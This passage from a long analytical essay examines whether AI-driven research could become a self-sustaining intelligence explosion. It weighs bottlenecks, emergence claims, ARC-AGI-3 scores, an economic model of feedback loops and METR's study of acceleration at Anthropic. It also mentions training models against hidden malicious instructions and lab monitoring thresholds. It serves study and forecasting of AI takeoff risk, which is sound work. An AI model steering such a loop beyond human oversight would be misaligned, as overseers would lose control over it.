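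Neither result is strong. The baseline version uses better data, but its result changes completely when the size of the largest models is taken into account, which should not happen if the baseline is the right model. The experiment version has a serious data problem. Whitfill and Wu didn't know how much computing power each company used for research, so they assumed it was always one third of the amount used for training, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This effectively assumes that the number of large experiments each company could run never changed.

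The baseline is also less robust than it first appears. When Whitfill and Wu use only the data from 2020 onwards, the elasticity falls to 1.49, and the margin of error easily includes one. When they calculate the price of computing power differently, it falls to 0.89, below the threshold of one. All the data come from companies with human staff, so they may be a poor guide to a laboratory where labour has suddenly become a thousand times as plentiful.

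AI researchers might get around the bottleneck by learning more from small experiments. If they could predict the result of a full-size experiment from one a thousandth as large, they could run a thousand times as many. But Whitfill and Wu point out that a fixed advantage like this doesn't change the conditions for an intelligence explosion. The AI would have to keep getting better at such predictions.

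### Data for skills that are hard to check

An AI company can produce almost unlimited practice material for mathematics and code, where answers are easy to check. Training other skills requires examples or judgements from people, or waiting to see how things turn out. Ord doubts that even unlimited computing power would let current methods succeed in areas where no program can rate the quality of the output.

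Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* describes a disagreement about how much the bottleneck matters. Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, expects AI to find much more efficient ways of learning fairly quickly, because humans show that it is possible. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, many orders of magnitude less practice than Waymo's self-driving cars needed. On this view, an AI that has mastered many digital tasks may need only a little human data to master the rest.

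Tom Reed, formerly of the Centre for the Governance of AI, argues that AI research itself requires skills for which the data don't yet exist, such as judging which ideas are promising, coordinating dozens of projects and running computing clusters the size of small cities. Much of this knowledge is in people's heads, and some of it depends on studies that nobody has done. Even if every employee of the chip-maker TSMC wore a camera and explained their work, he expects that collecting enough data to begin would take months and that the first attempt would fail. He thinks such delays could lengthen an AI takeoff by several years.

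Companies already spend billions of dollars a year on outside data, but they can't always get it quickly. Peter McIntyre runs Trajectory Labs, which builds practice environments for AI companies. Some of these environments train models to resist malicious instructions hidden in the text they read. Designing them takes good experts in attacking AI systems, who are scarce, and McIntyre warns that "if you try to do it too quickly, you'll just produce slop".

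Davidson is right that people are proof that more efficient learning is possible. But people usually learn to judge research ideas by doing research for years and seeing which projects work out, and a better learning method wouldn't remove the need for that experience. AI can instead gain experience by having thousands of copies work on different projects and pool what they learn. The copies would get through far more projects than any person, but they would still have to wait for the results. Reed's argument is therefore good evidence for a delay, but it isn't evidence that AI can never learn these skills.

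### Which obstacles could stop a loop

An obstacle stops a self-sustaining loop if it lowers the reproduction ratio below one before general intelligence arrives and nothing raises it again. A low enough ceiling on what neural networks or the available data can achieve would do this. So would a returns ratio below one, or a strict need for large experiments while computing power stays fixed. In the last two cases, the AI researchers could still make progress at a declining rate, as the example with λ = 0.4 shows, whereas a ceiling would end progress altogether.

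Slow tests, training runs, approvals and data collection lengthen each cycle of improvement but don't by themselves change the ratio. These delays matter a great deal for safety because they give people more time to notice a problem. Some can also be shortened. Eth and Davidson considered AI systems that make their successors quicker to train, although they don't suggest that this could continue indefinitely.

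Both Thorstad's comparison of transistors with intelligence and the proportionality thesis may hold on one scale of intelligence and fail on another. The returns ratio is more useful here because it concerns how much research gets done, but it doesn't measure whether the extra research leads to more general intelligence.

Premise 4 is harder to satisfy for three modules on a fixed computer than for an AI company. The modules can't buy more chips or hire experts to supply missing data, so a single bottleneck might limit them permanently. A company can often pay to remove a bottleneck, but if it has to keep doing so, its progress depends on outside inputs and the loop is not self-sustaining.

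## Whether general intelligence appears at a threshold

A loop above the threshold keeps getting better at whatever its tests reward. Premise 5 is that the ability it gains is general intelligence, and people who accept this may mean any of three claims. The strongest is that complexity alone produces generality, so a large enough collection of modules will become generally intelligent whatever the modules are for. A narrower claim is that generality appears suddenly once the right parts come together. The most cautious is that a loop which optimises AI research gets better at everything else as a by-product.

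### Complexity alone

Some very complex systems have no general intelligence. An African elephant's brain contains about 257 billion nerve cells, three times as many as a human brain, but nearly all of them are in the cerebellum, which mainly coordinates movement. Before training, a large language model has as many parameters (adjustable numbers) as it does afterwards, but it writes gibberish. Extra parts don't add computational universality, since Rule 110, a simple cellular automaton, already has it.

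Research on language models can give the impression that size is enough to produce general intelligence. *Emergence* (2025) quotes the definition of emergence that Jason Wei and colleagues adopted in 2022, "when quantitative changes in a system result in qualitative changes in behavior". *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) finds that researchers use the word both for sudden jumps in test scores as models grow and for abilities that nobody explicitly trained a model to have, such as legal reasoning.

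A model that learns to predict legal documents does better if it can follow legal reasoning, so its training rewards that ability even though nobody listed it as a goal. The ability doesn't come from complexity alone, though it can seem to because nobody asked for it. A loop of code optimisers gets no such reward for understanding the law, however many modules it has. General intelligence may require complexity, but there is no good evidence that complexity is sufficient.

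### Humans and chimpanzees

The best-known argument for a sudden appearance comes from evolution. A human brain is about three times as large as a chimpanzee's and has much the same regions, yet only humans have walked on the Moon. If such a modest change in brains made so much difference, one more addition might also turn a narrow AI system into a general one. Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the research institute MIRI, uses the comparison in its *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) to answer people who infer a limit for AI from the achievements of the smartest humans. Someone who had met only chimpanzees could have concluded by the same reasoning that nobody would ever reach the Moon.

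One reply is that culture accounts for most of the difference. Our species is about 300,000 years old, and for more than 95 percent of that time nobody farmed or wrote, although people's brains were much like ours. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich describes European explorers who starved in places where local people lived well, because the explorers lacked knowledge the locals had built up over generations. In 2007, Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tests to chimpanzees, orangutans and two-year-old children. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on problems with objects and quantities, but were much better at learning from others.

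Culture could also explain how a small difference in brains came to matter so much. Suppose each generation invents ten useful skills and passes on 90 percent of what it knows. The stock of knowledge levels off at 100 skills, where each generation forgets as many as it invents. If people pass on 99 percent, the stock levels off at 1,000, and at 99.9 percent it reaches 10,000. So a species that is slightly better at learning from others can end up knowing far more, even if no individual is much cleverer. If existing skills also help people invent new ones, the stock can grow without limit once inventions outpace forgetting. That would be a real threshold, but it would depend on teaching and memory across a whole population rather than on a particular level of brain complexity.

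Another reply, from Christiano, is that evolution never selected chimpanzees for science or technology, whereas AI developers select for the abilities they want. An ability that brings no advantage can stay near zero for millions of years, then appear when brains that evolved for other purposes happen to support it. Yudkowsky points out that evolution didn't select humans for building AI either, and that a system specialised in programming might be much better at building AI than we are. This is a good reason to doubt that human ability is a ceiling, but it doesn't show that such an ability would arrive suddenly.

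He also infers from the fossil record that the returns to brain size increased over the last few million years, because brains kept growing even though larger brains used more energy. That counts against diminishing returns, but the growth was gradual. The comparison with chimpanzees therefore shows that a modest change in a mind can have enormous consequences over time. It is much weaker evidence that generality appears at a threshold of complexity.

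### Jumps in language models

Researchers can compare language models of the same design at many sizes. Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if small models lack it and larger ones have it. For example, small versions of GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, failed almost completely at a set of arithmetic problems, but performance rose sharply at about 13 billion parameters. *Scaling Trends for Multi-Hop Contextual Reasoning in Mid-Scale Language Models* (2026) gives unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian as other examples. It also cites a warning by Ganguli and colleagues that dangerous abilities might appear just as unexpectedly.

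In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued that these jumps might result from how the models are scored. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the jumps appear in all-or-nothing scores, while the probability the model gives to each correct word rises smoothly and predictably. Schaeffer and colleagues found that more than 92 percent of the reported jumps in one large collection of tests appeared under one of two scoring methods, neither of which gives credit for a near miss. They also made image-recognition networks seem to acquire abilities suddenly by choosing a suitable scoring method.

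Suppose a task has ten steps, and a mistake in any of them makes the answer wrong. If a model gets each step right 80 percent of the time, and mistakes are independent, it gets the whole task right about 11 percent of the time (0.8¹⁰).

| Chance of getting one step right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
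| 99% | 90% |

Anyone who saw only the right-hand column would think nothing happened for a long time and then the ability appeared. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends that before claiming a real jump, researchers use a graded score where they can, compare tasks of similar difficulty, vary the prompts, remove worked examples from them, and look for signs of progress inside the model that come before the visible jump.

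A jump that comes from the scoring can still matter. A company that wants AI to run experiments gains nothing from nine correct steps if the tenth ruins the result. In a self-improvement loop where each attempt takes ten steps, raising the success rate per step from 80 to 95 percent could raise the share of attempts that produce a usable gain from 11 to 60 percent. That could push the reproduction ratio past one without any sudden change in intelligence.

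Some jumps probably reflect a change inside the model. In 2024, Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found that performance on certain tasks stayed at chance until a model's average prediction error fell below a particular level, even when they used graded scores. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes in very small models. *Scaling Trends* also reports results consistent with a sudden transition, but it compared too few models to confirm one.

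The clearest known mechanism is the induction head, which Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic studied in 2022. If a text has mentioned Ada Lovelace and the word "Ada" comes up again, the induction head helps the model predict "Lovelace". It needs two parts in different layers of the network. One labels each word with the word before it, so that "Lovelace" carries the label "Ada". The other finds the word whose label matches the current word and copies it. In the models Olsson's team examined, the mechanism formed during a short stretch of training, and the models' ability to learn from earlier text improved sharply at the same time. This matters for the wider dispute because, according to *Large Language Models and Emergence*, some researchers think that many emergent abilities are really an improved ability to use examples in the prompt.

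The right parts can come together and suddenly produce a new skill, but it doesn't follow that general intelligence arrives this way. In 2023, Eric Michaud and colleagues proposed that a model learns a huge number of separate skills, each abruptly but at different points. On this view, total performance improves smoothly because the jumps average out. General intelligence would arrive suddenly only if a great many jumps happened together, or if most other skills depended on a single mechanism.

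In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) makes the stronger claim that the relationship between computing power and performance shows no phase transition across more than six orders of magnitude. He argues that this undermines the idea that AI only needs to reach a critical threshold. Smooth overall progress is evidence against one big jump in the range that researchers have measured, but his chart is weak evidence of smoothness. He calculated its curve from the growth of computing power and an assumed formula, so it would have been smooth however the models performed. He also treats falling yearly gains on MMLU, a popular knowledge test, as a sign of diminishing returns. But gains have to shrink as scores approach 100 percent, so the test can hide progress, whereas all-or-nothing scoring can exaggerate it.

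*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) describes a stricter definition, on which an ability is emergent only if nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from smaller models. Whether an ability is emergent then depends partly on who is forecasting. It also depends on which models exist, since developers who built only large models would never see the small ones fail. Better measurements could settle some cases. The blogger thezvi reports in *AI #197* that OpenAI has published the perplexity of its base models over time and proposed it as a way to track progress. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next word, so it has no pass mark that could make gradual improvement look like a jump.

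### What a rise on ARC-AGI-3 can show

ARC-AGI-3 tests learning in unfamiliar environments, using small puzzle games on a grid of coloured cells. Players get no instructions and have to discover the rules and the goal by trying moves. When the test was released in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50 percent, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026). In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent under comparable conditions, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

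The scoring makes this look more like the sudden arrival of a general ability than it is. On each level, the score is the human baseline's number of moves divided by the AI's number, squared, so an AI that takes twice as many moves scores 25 percent. Later levels count for more, and a player can reach them only by finishing the earlier ones. Suppose a model has a 50 percent chance of finishing each level it reaches and needs twice the baseline number of moves. On games with five levels, it scores about 3 percent. If its chance rises to 90 percent and it needs only the baseline number of moves, it scores about 69 percent.

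The scoring can't explain the whole rise, though. The foundation stops a model once it has used five times as many moves as the median person, so a completed level normally earns at least about 4 percent. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.50 percent in total, so it completed no more than roughly an eighth of the levels, with later levels weighted more heavily. Astra must have completed at least 62.7 percent by the same weighting, because the rules cap each game's score at the share completed.

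TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports intermediate scores of 7.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, and 30.2 percent for Claude Opus 5. Scores rose very quickly over six months, but in steps rather than a single leap. The foundation's statement that humans can solve every game means that at least two of the ten people who tried each one finished it, not that people typically score 100 percent. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would have scored 48 percent on the public games.

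The best evidence in these results that joining parts can produce a sudden gain comes from memory. In the standard harness, the software that connects a model to a task, a model keeps only the notes it chooses to write down. With a harness that also preserved its private reasoning and summarised long histories, Astra scored 99.9 percent. Even with its reasoning effort set to "none", it scored 96.7 percent with this harness, compared with 35.2 percent in the standard one. OpenAI had already found that the same two changes raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 percent. A capable model can fail at games that it learns easily once it can remember what it has worked out.

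Joining parts doesn't always have such a broad effect. Another harness, which researchers built after studying three of the public games, raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 percent on a variant of one game but left it at 0 on another. In all these cases, people added the parts to a language model that already had broad abilities. Nobody has obtained a comparable result by connecting narrow modules.

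ARC Prize also found something like a threshold within individual games. A model that has understood a game's rules generally plays about as efficiently as a person, while one that hasn't makes no progress. ARC Prize's staff had expected even successful models to need many more moves than people. Understanding may well be close to all-or-nothing for one small game, but it can still spread gradually across many games as a model comes to understand more of them.

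Astra improved on some tests but not others, which isn't what you would expect if it had crossed a threshold to general intelligence. TNW reports that it scored 61 on a broad index by the firm Artificial Analysis, the same as the model it replaced, and did worse than that model on tests of banking support and scientific programming. The firm released a harder version of the index the next day, so the matching scores may be a poor guide to how the two models compare on the most difficult tasks.

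Practice on similar puzzles could also explain part of the rise. The foundation suspects that this happened with its earlier tests, because Google's Gemini 3 used their colour codes correctly without being told them. It made the private games in ARC-AGI-3 different from the public ones so that such practice would help less. ARC Prize regards Astra as a step change but doesn't claim that it is generally intelligent, since the games have fixed rules and goals and the real world is far more open-ended. Companies built these models with large teams and new computing power, so the scores can't measure what a self-improvement loop would achieve without outside help.

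### Whether intelligence can grow on its own

François Chollet, who designed ARC-AGI-3, argued in a 2017 essay, *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, that there is no such thing as general intelligence. In his view, a brain is one part of a system that includes a body, an environment and a culture, and each mind specialises in its own way of life. A human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days, and children who grow up without human company never acquire normal language. On this view, improving the brain alone would be like speeding up the conveyor belt in a factory and expecting more output. Chollet also observed that people with exceptionally high IQs don't gain exceptional power over the world.

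He supported this with the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no method beats random guessing when you average over every possible problem. Yudkowsky replies that most possible problems have no pattern at all, whereas the real world has many. He illustrates this with ways of predicting coin tosses. A rule that always gives heads a 73 percent chance works for only one kind of coin. Laplace's rule of succession instead learns from experience. After M heads and N tails, it gives heads a probability of

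(M + 1) / (M + N + 2).

After 150 heads and 75 tails, Laplace's rule gives heads a probability of about 67 percent on the next toss. The rule can learn any bias, but it cannot detect that a sequence repeats heads, tails, tails. A person notices the pattern, so a person is a more general predictor than Laplace's rule, which is more general than the fixed guess. This ranking doesn't require any of them to be good at every possible problem.

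Yudkowsky agrees that a mind needs some experience of its environment to learn a particular skill, but denies that it must need a lot. AlphaGo Zero surpassed everything people knew about Go after three days of playing against itself. He also argues that all human brains are nearly the same, so we can learn little from the lives of geniuses about a mind that thinks a million times faster.

He has the stronger argument about generality. Astra's results also count against the strongest form of Chollet's claim. With the better memory, it used 51.7 percent fewer moves per level than the human baseline, so its developers had reduced the amount of experience it needed in new environments. But Go and puzzle games are small environments simulated on a computer. Luuk separates intelligence from knowledge, which preserves what is right in Chollet's view. If two systems have the same knowledge and computing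 power, the more intelligent one is the one whose proposals pass tests more often. Developers can raise intelligence in this sense without changing the environment. What the system can then achieve still depends on what it knows and what it has access to, and three modules that deal only with code have very little of either.

### General ability without a general agent

The engineer Eric Drexler argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that AI might be able to do almost everything without any single system becoming generally intelligent. He described "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of systems that each do a limited job, such as translating text or designing circuits. Some of these services develop and test new ones. When people want something that no existing service can do, they build one that can. The collection as a whole is then general, although no single agent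 inside it pursues broad goals of its own. Recursive self-improvement happens as AI automates research and better services help to build better services.

Drexler's is the most favourable account of self-optimising modules, because it explains how narrow parts could add up to general ability. It also needs no threshold, since the range of tasks can widen one service at a time. But someone or something has to divide an unfamiliar problem into jobs for the services, notice when the division is wrong and combine the results. A program that does this for any problem has much of what people mean by general intelligence. Drexler could reply that coordination is also a limited job with a budget and a deadline. That is a good answer to worries about a program with its own long-term goals, but the coordinating program would still need broad understanding.

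Developments in AI since 2019 give his account mixed support. A single language model now does work that he might have expected many separate systems to do, partly because what it learns from one kind of text helps it with others. But companies usually give that model limited jobs and surround it with other software, and its abilities depend heavily on this arrangement. TNW points out that Astra's 99.9 percent figure is for an assembled system, not the model alone.

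### Generality as a by-product

The remaining claim is that improving AI research improves everything else. This depends on which part of the research improves. AlphaEvolve cut Gemini's training time by 1 percent, and that reduction applies to everything Gemini learns. A better training method could likewise help with law and medicine even if researchers tested it only on code. Reasoning models provide some evidence for this. *ARC-AGI-3* attributes the first real progress on the foundation's earlier puzzles to training these models to think through a problem step by step. Increasing model size alone had not solved the puzzles.

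In the same paper, from April 2026, the foundation argued that reasoning models can automate work only where the underlying model already knows enough about the field and a program can check exactly whether an answer is right. Providing that knowledge and those checks is expensive, so the foundation expected companies to extend AI to new fields one at a time, starting with the most profitable. Astra has since succeeded at learning unfamiliar games, which suggests that the foundation may have been too pessimistic about learning without such help. But the games still signalled when a level was finished, and many kinds of work give no signal that clear.

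The by-product claim is therefore plausible for a laboratory whose loop includes a broad language model, as long as the laboratory can get data and reliable feedback from other fields. The loop then improves something that was already fairly general. The three code modules contain nothing that general. A thousandfold faster optimiser would train a language model more cheaply, but somebody would first have to add one to the loop.

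## How strong the feedback is in practice

If a loop passes the threshold, it will probably be one at an AI company. Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Claude now writes more than 90 percent of contributions to Anthropic's code, according to The Korea Times' *Will Anthropic's IPO lead to better AI regulation?* (2026). OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power devoted to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

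These figures show how much work AI does, but the reproduction ratio depends on how much faster AI research goes when the AI gets slightly better. Eight times as much code doesn't mean eight times as much research, for example. METR (2026) estimated how much this extra code might raise a researcher's total output. If coding took half of the researcher's time before AI, then under a standard economic model output grows by the square root of eight, or about 2.8 times. METR found a more than twofold gain in every model it considered, provided that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be.

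### Adding up the feedback loops

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) provides a more direct test, using elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which an output changes when one input rises by 1 percent and the other inputs stay the same. If 1 percent more fertiliser produces 0.3 percent more wheat, the elasticity is 0.3.

Cunningham and colleagues' basic model has two feedback loops. In the first, better algorithms directly affect the search for further improvements, because earlier discoveries can help with later ones but also use up the easy ideas. In the second, which they call the core feedback loop, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds better algorithms. They multiply the elasticities along each loop to get its strength, then add the two strengths. If the total is above one, progress accelerates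 even with human labour and computing power fixed.

Suppose that a 1 percent gain in algorithmic efficiency directly raises the rate of further gains by 0.5 percent. It also makes AI 2 percent more capable, and each percent of capability raises the rate of further gains by 0.3 percent. The core loop, which runs through AI capability, then has a strength of 2 × 0.3 = 0.6. Adding the direct effect gives 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1, which is the growth exponent measured at one moment. Progress accelerates because the total is above 1, although neither the direct effect nor the core loop would be strong enough alone. The same numbers give a reproduction ratio of 0.6 / (1 − 0.5) = 1.2. The growth exponent and the reproduction ratio always pass 1 together.

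Because the elasticities multiply, one low value can stop the whole loop from accelerating progress. If AI researchers had to wait for experiments, and the last elasticity fell from 0.3 to 0.2, the total would be 0.9 and progress would no longer accelerate by itself. Whitfill and Wu tried to measure this bottleneck, but their results were inconclusive.

A larger version of the model includes money. Better AI earns more revenue, which pays for more chips and data, and these improve the AI further. A company whose core loop has a ratio of 0.7 could pass the threshold if these financial loops added more than 0.3. Cunningham and colleagues expect them to be slower, though, and AI companies still fund much of their spending with outside investment, which counts as part of the feedback only if it arrives because the AI got better.

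### The 15 percent threshold

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many AI tests into one score. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7.

They estimate that algorithmic efficiency has tripled each year and that research effort, counting both staff and the chips used for experiments, has roughly tripled too. So each doubling of efficiency has come with a doubling of effort. Doubling the computing power used to train a model adds about 4.5 points to its score, and they assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency does the same. For progress to keep its pace without outside help, a 4.5-point gain must double research productivity, which is an increase of about 15 percent per point, continuously compounded.

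The actual figure is much harder to estimate. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than 3.7 Sonnet. In a more recent survey, Anthropic's engineers said that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, so the reproduction ratio would be about 9/15, or 0.6. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, and human work is only one input to research. A twofold gain would be about 4 percent per point.

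However, 9 percent is an average, and the effect of each point is probably growing. Suppose productivity rose by half over the first ten points, then to four times its original level over the last six. The average would be the same, but each of the last six points would have added about 16 percent, which is above the threshold.

The 15 percent figure is also uncertain, because it depends on how fast algorithms have been improving. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates ranging from 2.5-fold a year, for the first stage of training the largest models, to tenfold a year, for the whole development process. The table shows how the threshold changes across these estimates if research effort still triples each year.

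| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Research gain needed per index point |
|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 18 percent |
| 3-fold | 15 percent |
| 3.5-fold | 13 percent |
| 10-fold | 7 percent |

With the highest estimate, a gain of 9 percent per point would be enough. But research effort may also have grown much faster than threefold lately, because AI companies use AI so much more for coding, and that would raise the threshold again. Outsiders have almost no data on what companies spend on running AI for research. A reasonable best guess is that the loop is not yet self-sustaining, but the numbers behind that guess could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

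### When only narrow abilities accelerate

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capability, which helps improve algorithms, from the broad capability that matters for the rest of the economy. Their condition for a self-sustaining acceleration in algorithms depends only on narrow capability. A company's AI could therefore keep getting better at finding faster training methods while its work in law or medicine improved slowly. They think this narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term, mainly in tasks with answers that are easy to check, such as software and mathematics.

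This makes premise 5 something researchers could measure. For broad capability to accelerate too, better algorithms must keep improving it fast enough. They might not if, for example, skills outside programming need data that better algorithms can't replace. They could also start doing so suddenly. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a narrow system might discover a way for models to learn from far fewer examples, which would help with almost everything.

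A narrow acceleration can also stop on its own. The steps that AI can't speed up become bottlenecks, as in Thorstad's argument. If AI can improve only one of two equally costly stages of training, for example, training never becomes more than twice as efficient. Some methods also have a low limit. Code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its use of the chip. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a "growth spurt". In its early stages, people inside a laboratory might not be able to tell it from the start of a much larger acceleration.

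### METR's study of Anthropic

The most detailed evidence about a real company comes from a study of Anthropic that METR conducted at the company's invitation and published on 5 November 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR worked with the company's internal data from 12 August to 29 October. METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for such work, although AI companies give it free use of their models, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

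*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes much of METR's report. METR saw test scores for unreleased models and data on algorithms, computing power and staffing, and it interviewed about 15 key employees. Its main published measure is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. On that index, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Taking everything into account, METR thinks the pace of progress on well-specified tasks has roughly doubled, but it would not be surprised if the true speedup were 1.3 or 3 times.

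An earlier estimate, which Anthropic published with Claude Haiku 5.5, was 1.7. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of these models, the last of which finished training in September or October.

METR is confident that faster growth in computing power didn't cause the scores to start rising faster. Rodriguez explains in *AI is now building AI twice as fast* that new staff, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration, but METR doubts that these could explain why it continued. The timing also fits feedback from AI-written code, since the scores began to rise faster at about the time Claude became good enough to write code by itself for hours.

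METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, though it considers this number very uncertain. If Anthropic used to make one year of progress per year and now makes two, AI would account for 0.8 of the extra year. Without AI, the company would make 1.2 years of progress per year.

AI helps mostly as an assistant to researchers. One researcher told METR that people could give Claude ten ideas at once and see which worked. METR found few fully autonomous contributions, but expected them to matter more soon. Anthropic's own figures also suggest growing autonomy. According to Rodriguez, Claude did about a quarter of the company's research work from start to finish in August, under human supervision, up from almost none earlier in the year. Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings behind these figures, so they deserve some caution.

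METR also looked for bottlenecks in algorithms, computing power, experiments and data, and saw no evidence of a serious one in the next 12 months. It changed its view several times as new information came in, and it isn't confident in the result. The finding is still useful evidence that progress isn't about to stall. It is weaker evidence about a company whose AI labour has grown a thousandfold while its chips stayed the same, because no such company exists.

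### Reasons to doubt the doubling

Outsiders can't check much of this. METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the removals in a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and would give other developers a "roadmap" for going faster. He also said many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis in the coming weeks.

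McCandlish's argument is a good reason not to publish training methods. But withholding them means people have to trust METR's judgement on the most important questions, including how much of the acceleration comes from AI and whether a bottleneck is near. METR's researchers disagreed among themselves on some points.

Rodriguez describes Ord's different reading of the scores. Mythos, one of Anthropic's strongest models, came from a much larger training run than its predecessors, and such a run usually brings a one-off jump. After allowing for that jump, Ord gets an acceleration of only 1.4. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replies that METR based its conclusion mainly on other evidence, which Anthropic left out of the public version. METR does say that this hidden evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. That is a fair defence of METR, but outsiders can't use it to choose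 between 1.4 and 1.9.

Thezvi concedes that the scores of released models alone are compatible with a single jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace. The newer internal models make that explanation less plausible. The economist Karthik Tadepalli tested METR's result against public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but ended up convinced.

Scores can also start rising faster for reasons unrelated to AI doing research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI capability, and attributed it to reasoning models. People could have invented these models without help from AI. But reasoning models first appeared in 2024, so the earlier period METR used for comparison already included them.

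METR notes that progress in the earlier period, from 2023 to 2025, may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more impressive. Anthropic's acceleration also looks smaller when METR compares Anthropic's models with those of other companies. Anthropic may have been catching up, or its competitors may have tuned their models more closely to the tests. The index covers tasks whose answers are easy to grade, so nobody knows whether messier work has sped up as much.

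Researchers' own estimates don't settle how strong the feedback is. In informal polls in October, Anthropic employees who used its best internal model said that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treats this as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and the company's productivity may not rise as much as an individual's. Technical workers in METR's May 2026 survey reported smaller gains, saying that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable a year later. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew that people had overestimated these gains before.

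Controlled experiments are likely to understate how much AI helps, whereas surveys probably overstate it. The experiments measure AI's effect by having people do some tasks without it. In February 2026, METR reported that developers had started to hold back the tasks where AI would save them the most time, because they didn't want to do them by hand. Experiments that leave out these tasks miss the largest gains.

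### What a doubled pace implies about the ratio

Even if the pace of progress has doubled, the loop may not have passed the threshold, because Anthropic's outside inputs, including computing power, kept growing throughout. A self-sustaining loop has to accelerate without that growth.

A feedback loop below the threshold amplifies its inputs, as Fermi's pile amplified stray neutrons. In the equations of Cunningham and colleagues, feedback multiplies the pace of progress by the same factor, 1/(1 − R), where R is the reproduction ratio. This holds if outside inputs grow at a steady rate and the feedback has had time to take full effect. A ratio of one half therefore doubles the pace, which then rises no further.

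The next table applies the formula in reverse. For a given increase in pace, it shows the ratio that would be needed if AI caused the whole increase.

| Increase in pace | Implied reproduction ratio |
|---|---|
| 1.4 times (Ord's reading) | 0.29 |
| 1.9 times (METR's estimate from the scores) | 0.47 |
| 2.8 times (the top of METR's interval) | 0.64 |

If AI accounts for only 80 percent of a doubling, the ratio is 0.4. The calculation based on engineers' productivity gave about 0.6, which would eventually make progress 2.5 times as fast. Two rather different methods therefore put the ratio at roughly half of the 1 needed for the loop to sustain itself, although both depend on information from Anthropic.

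The weak point in this reasoning is the assumption that the feedback has already taken full effect. A loop with a ratio of 1.1 would also reach a doubled pace, but its pace would then keep rising instead of levelling off. A year of faster progress is too short to show which is happening. METR says that the acceleration may itself be increasing, and that it can't rule out much faster progress within six months.

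Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to thezvi. Rodriguez reports that he now says the study greatly raised his estimate of the chance of superintelligence within one to two years. He is right that the feedback is stronger than he expected. But superintelligence that soon would also require the pace of progress to keep increasing, and the published figures don't show whether it will.

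A crossing may go unnoticed when it happens. The ratio can pass one without an immediate jump in progress, as Burtsev's model shows, and steady purchases of chips would make the change even harder to see. A company could also double its pace of progress by shortening its generation time, without changing the ratio. People therefore need to measure the feedback itself. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish how fast their algorithms improve, how they divide their research budgets, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. They also suggest a randomised experiment in which some researchers get a more capable model than others. The difference in their output would be close to the number missing from the 15 percent test.

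### The thresholds in safety policies

Anthropic and OpenAI have written thresholds for AI-driven research into their safety policies, but neither defines them by a reproduction ratio. Anthropic's threshold is the point at which AI's help doubles the pace of progress. According to Rodriguez, the company plans by then to have made its models much harder to steal and to be monitoring its internal AI development.

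OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 defines its levels by both capability and speed. A model reaches the "High" level if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. It reaches the "Critical" level if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and keeps up that speed for several months.

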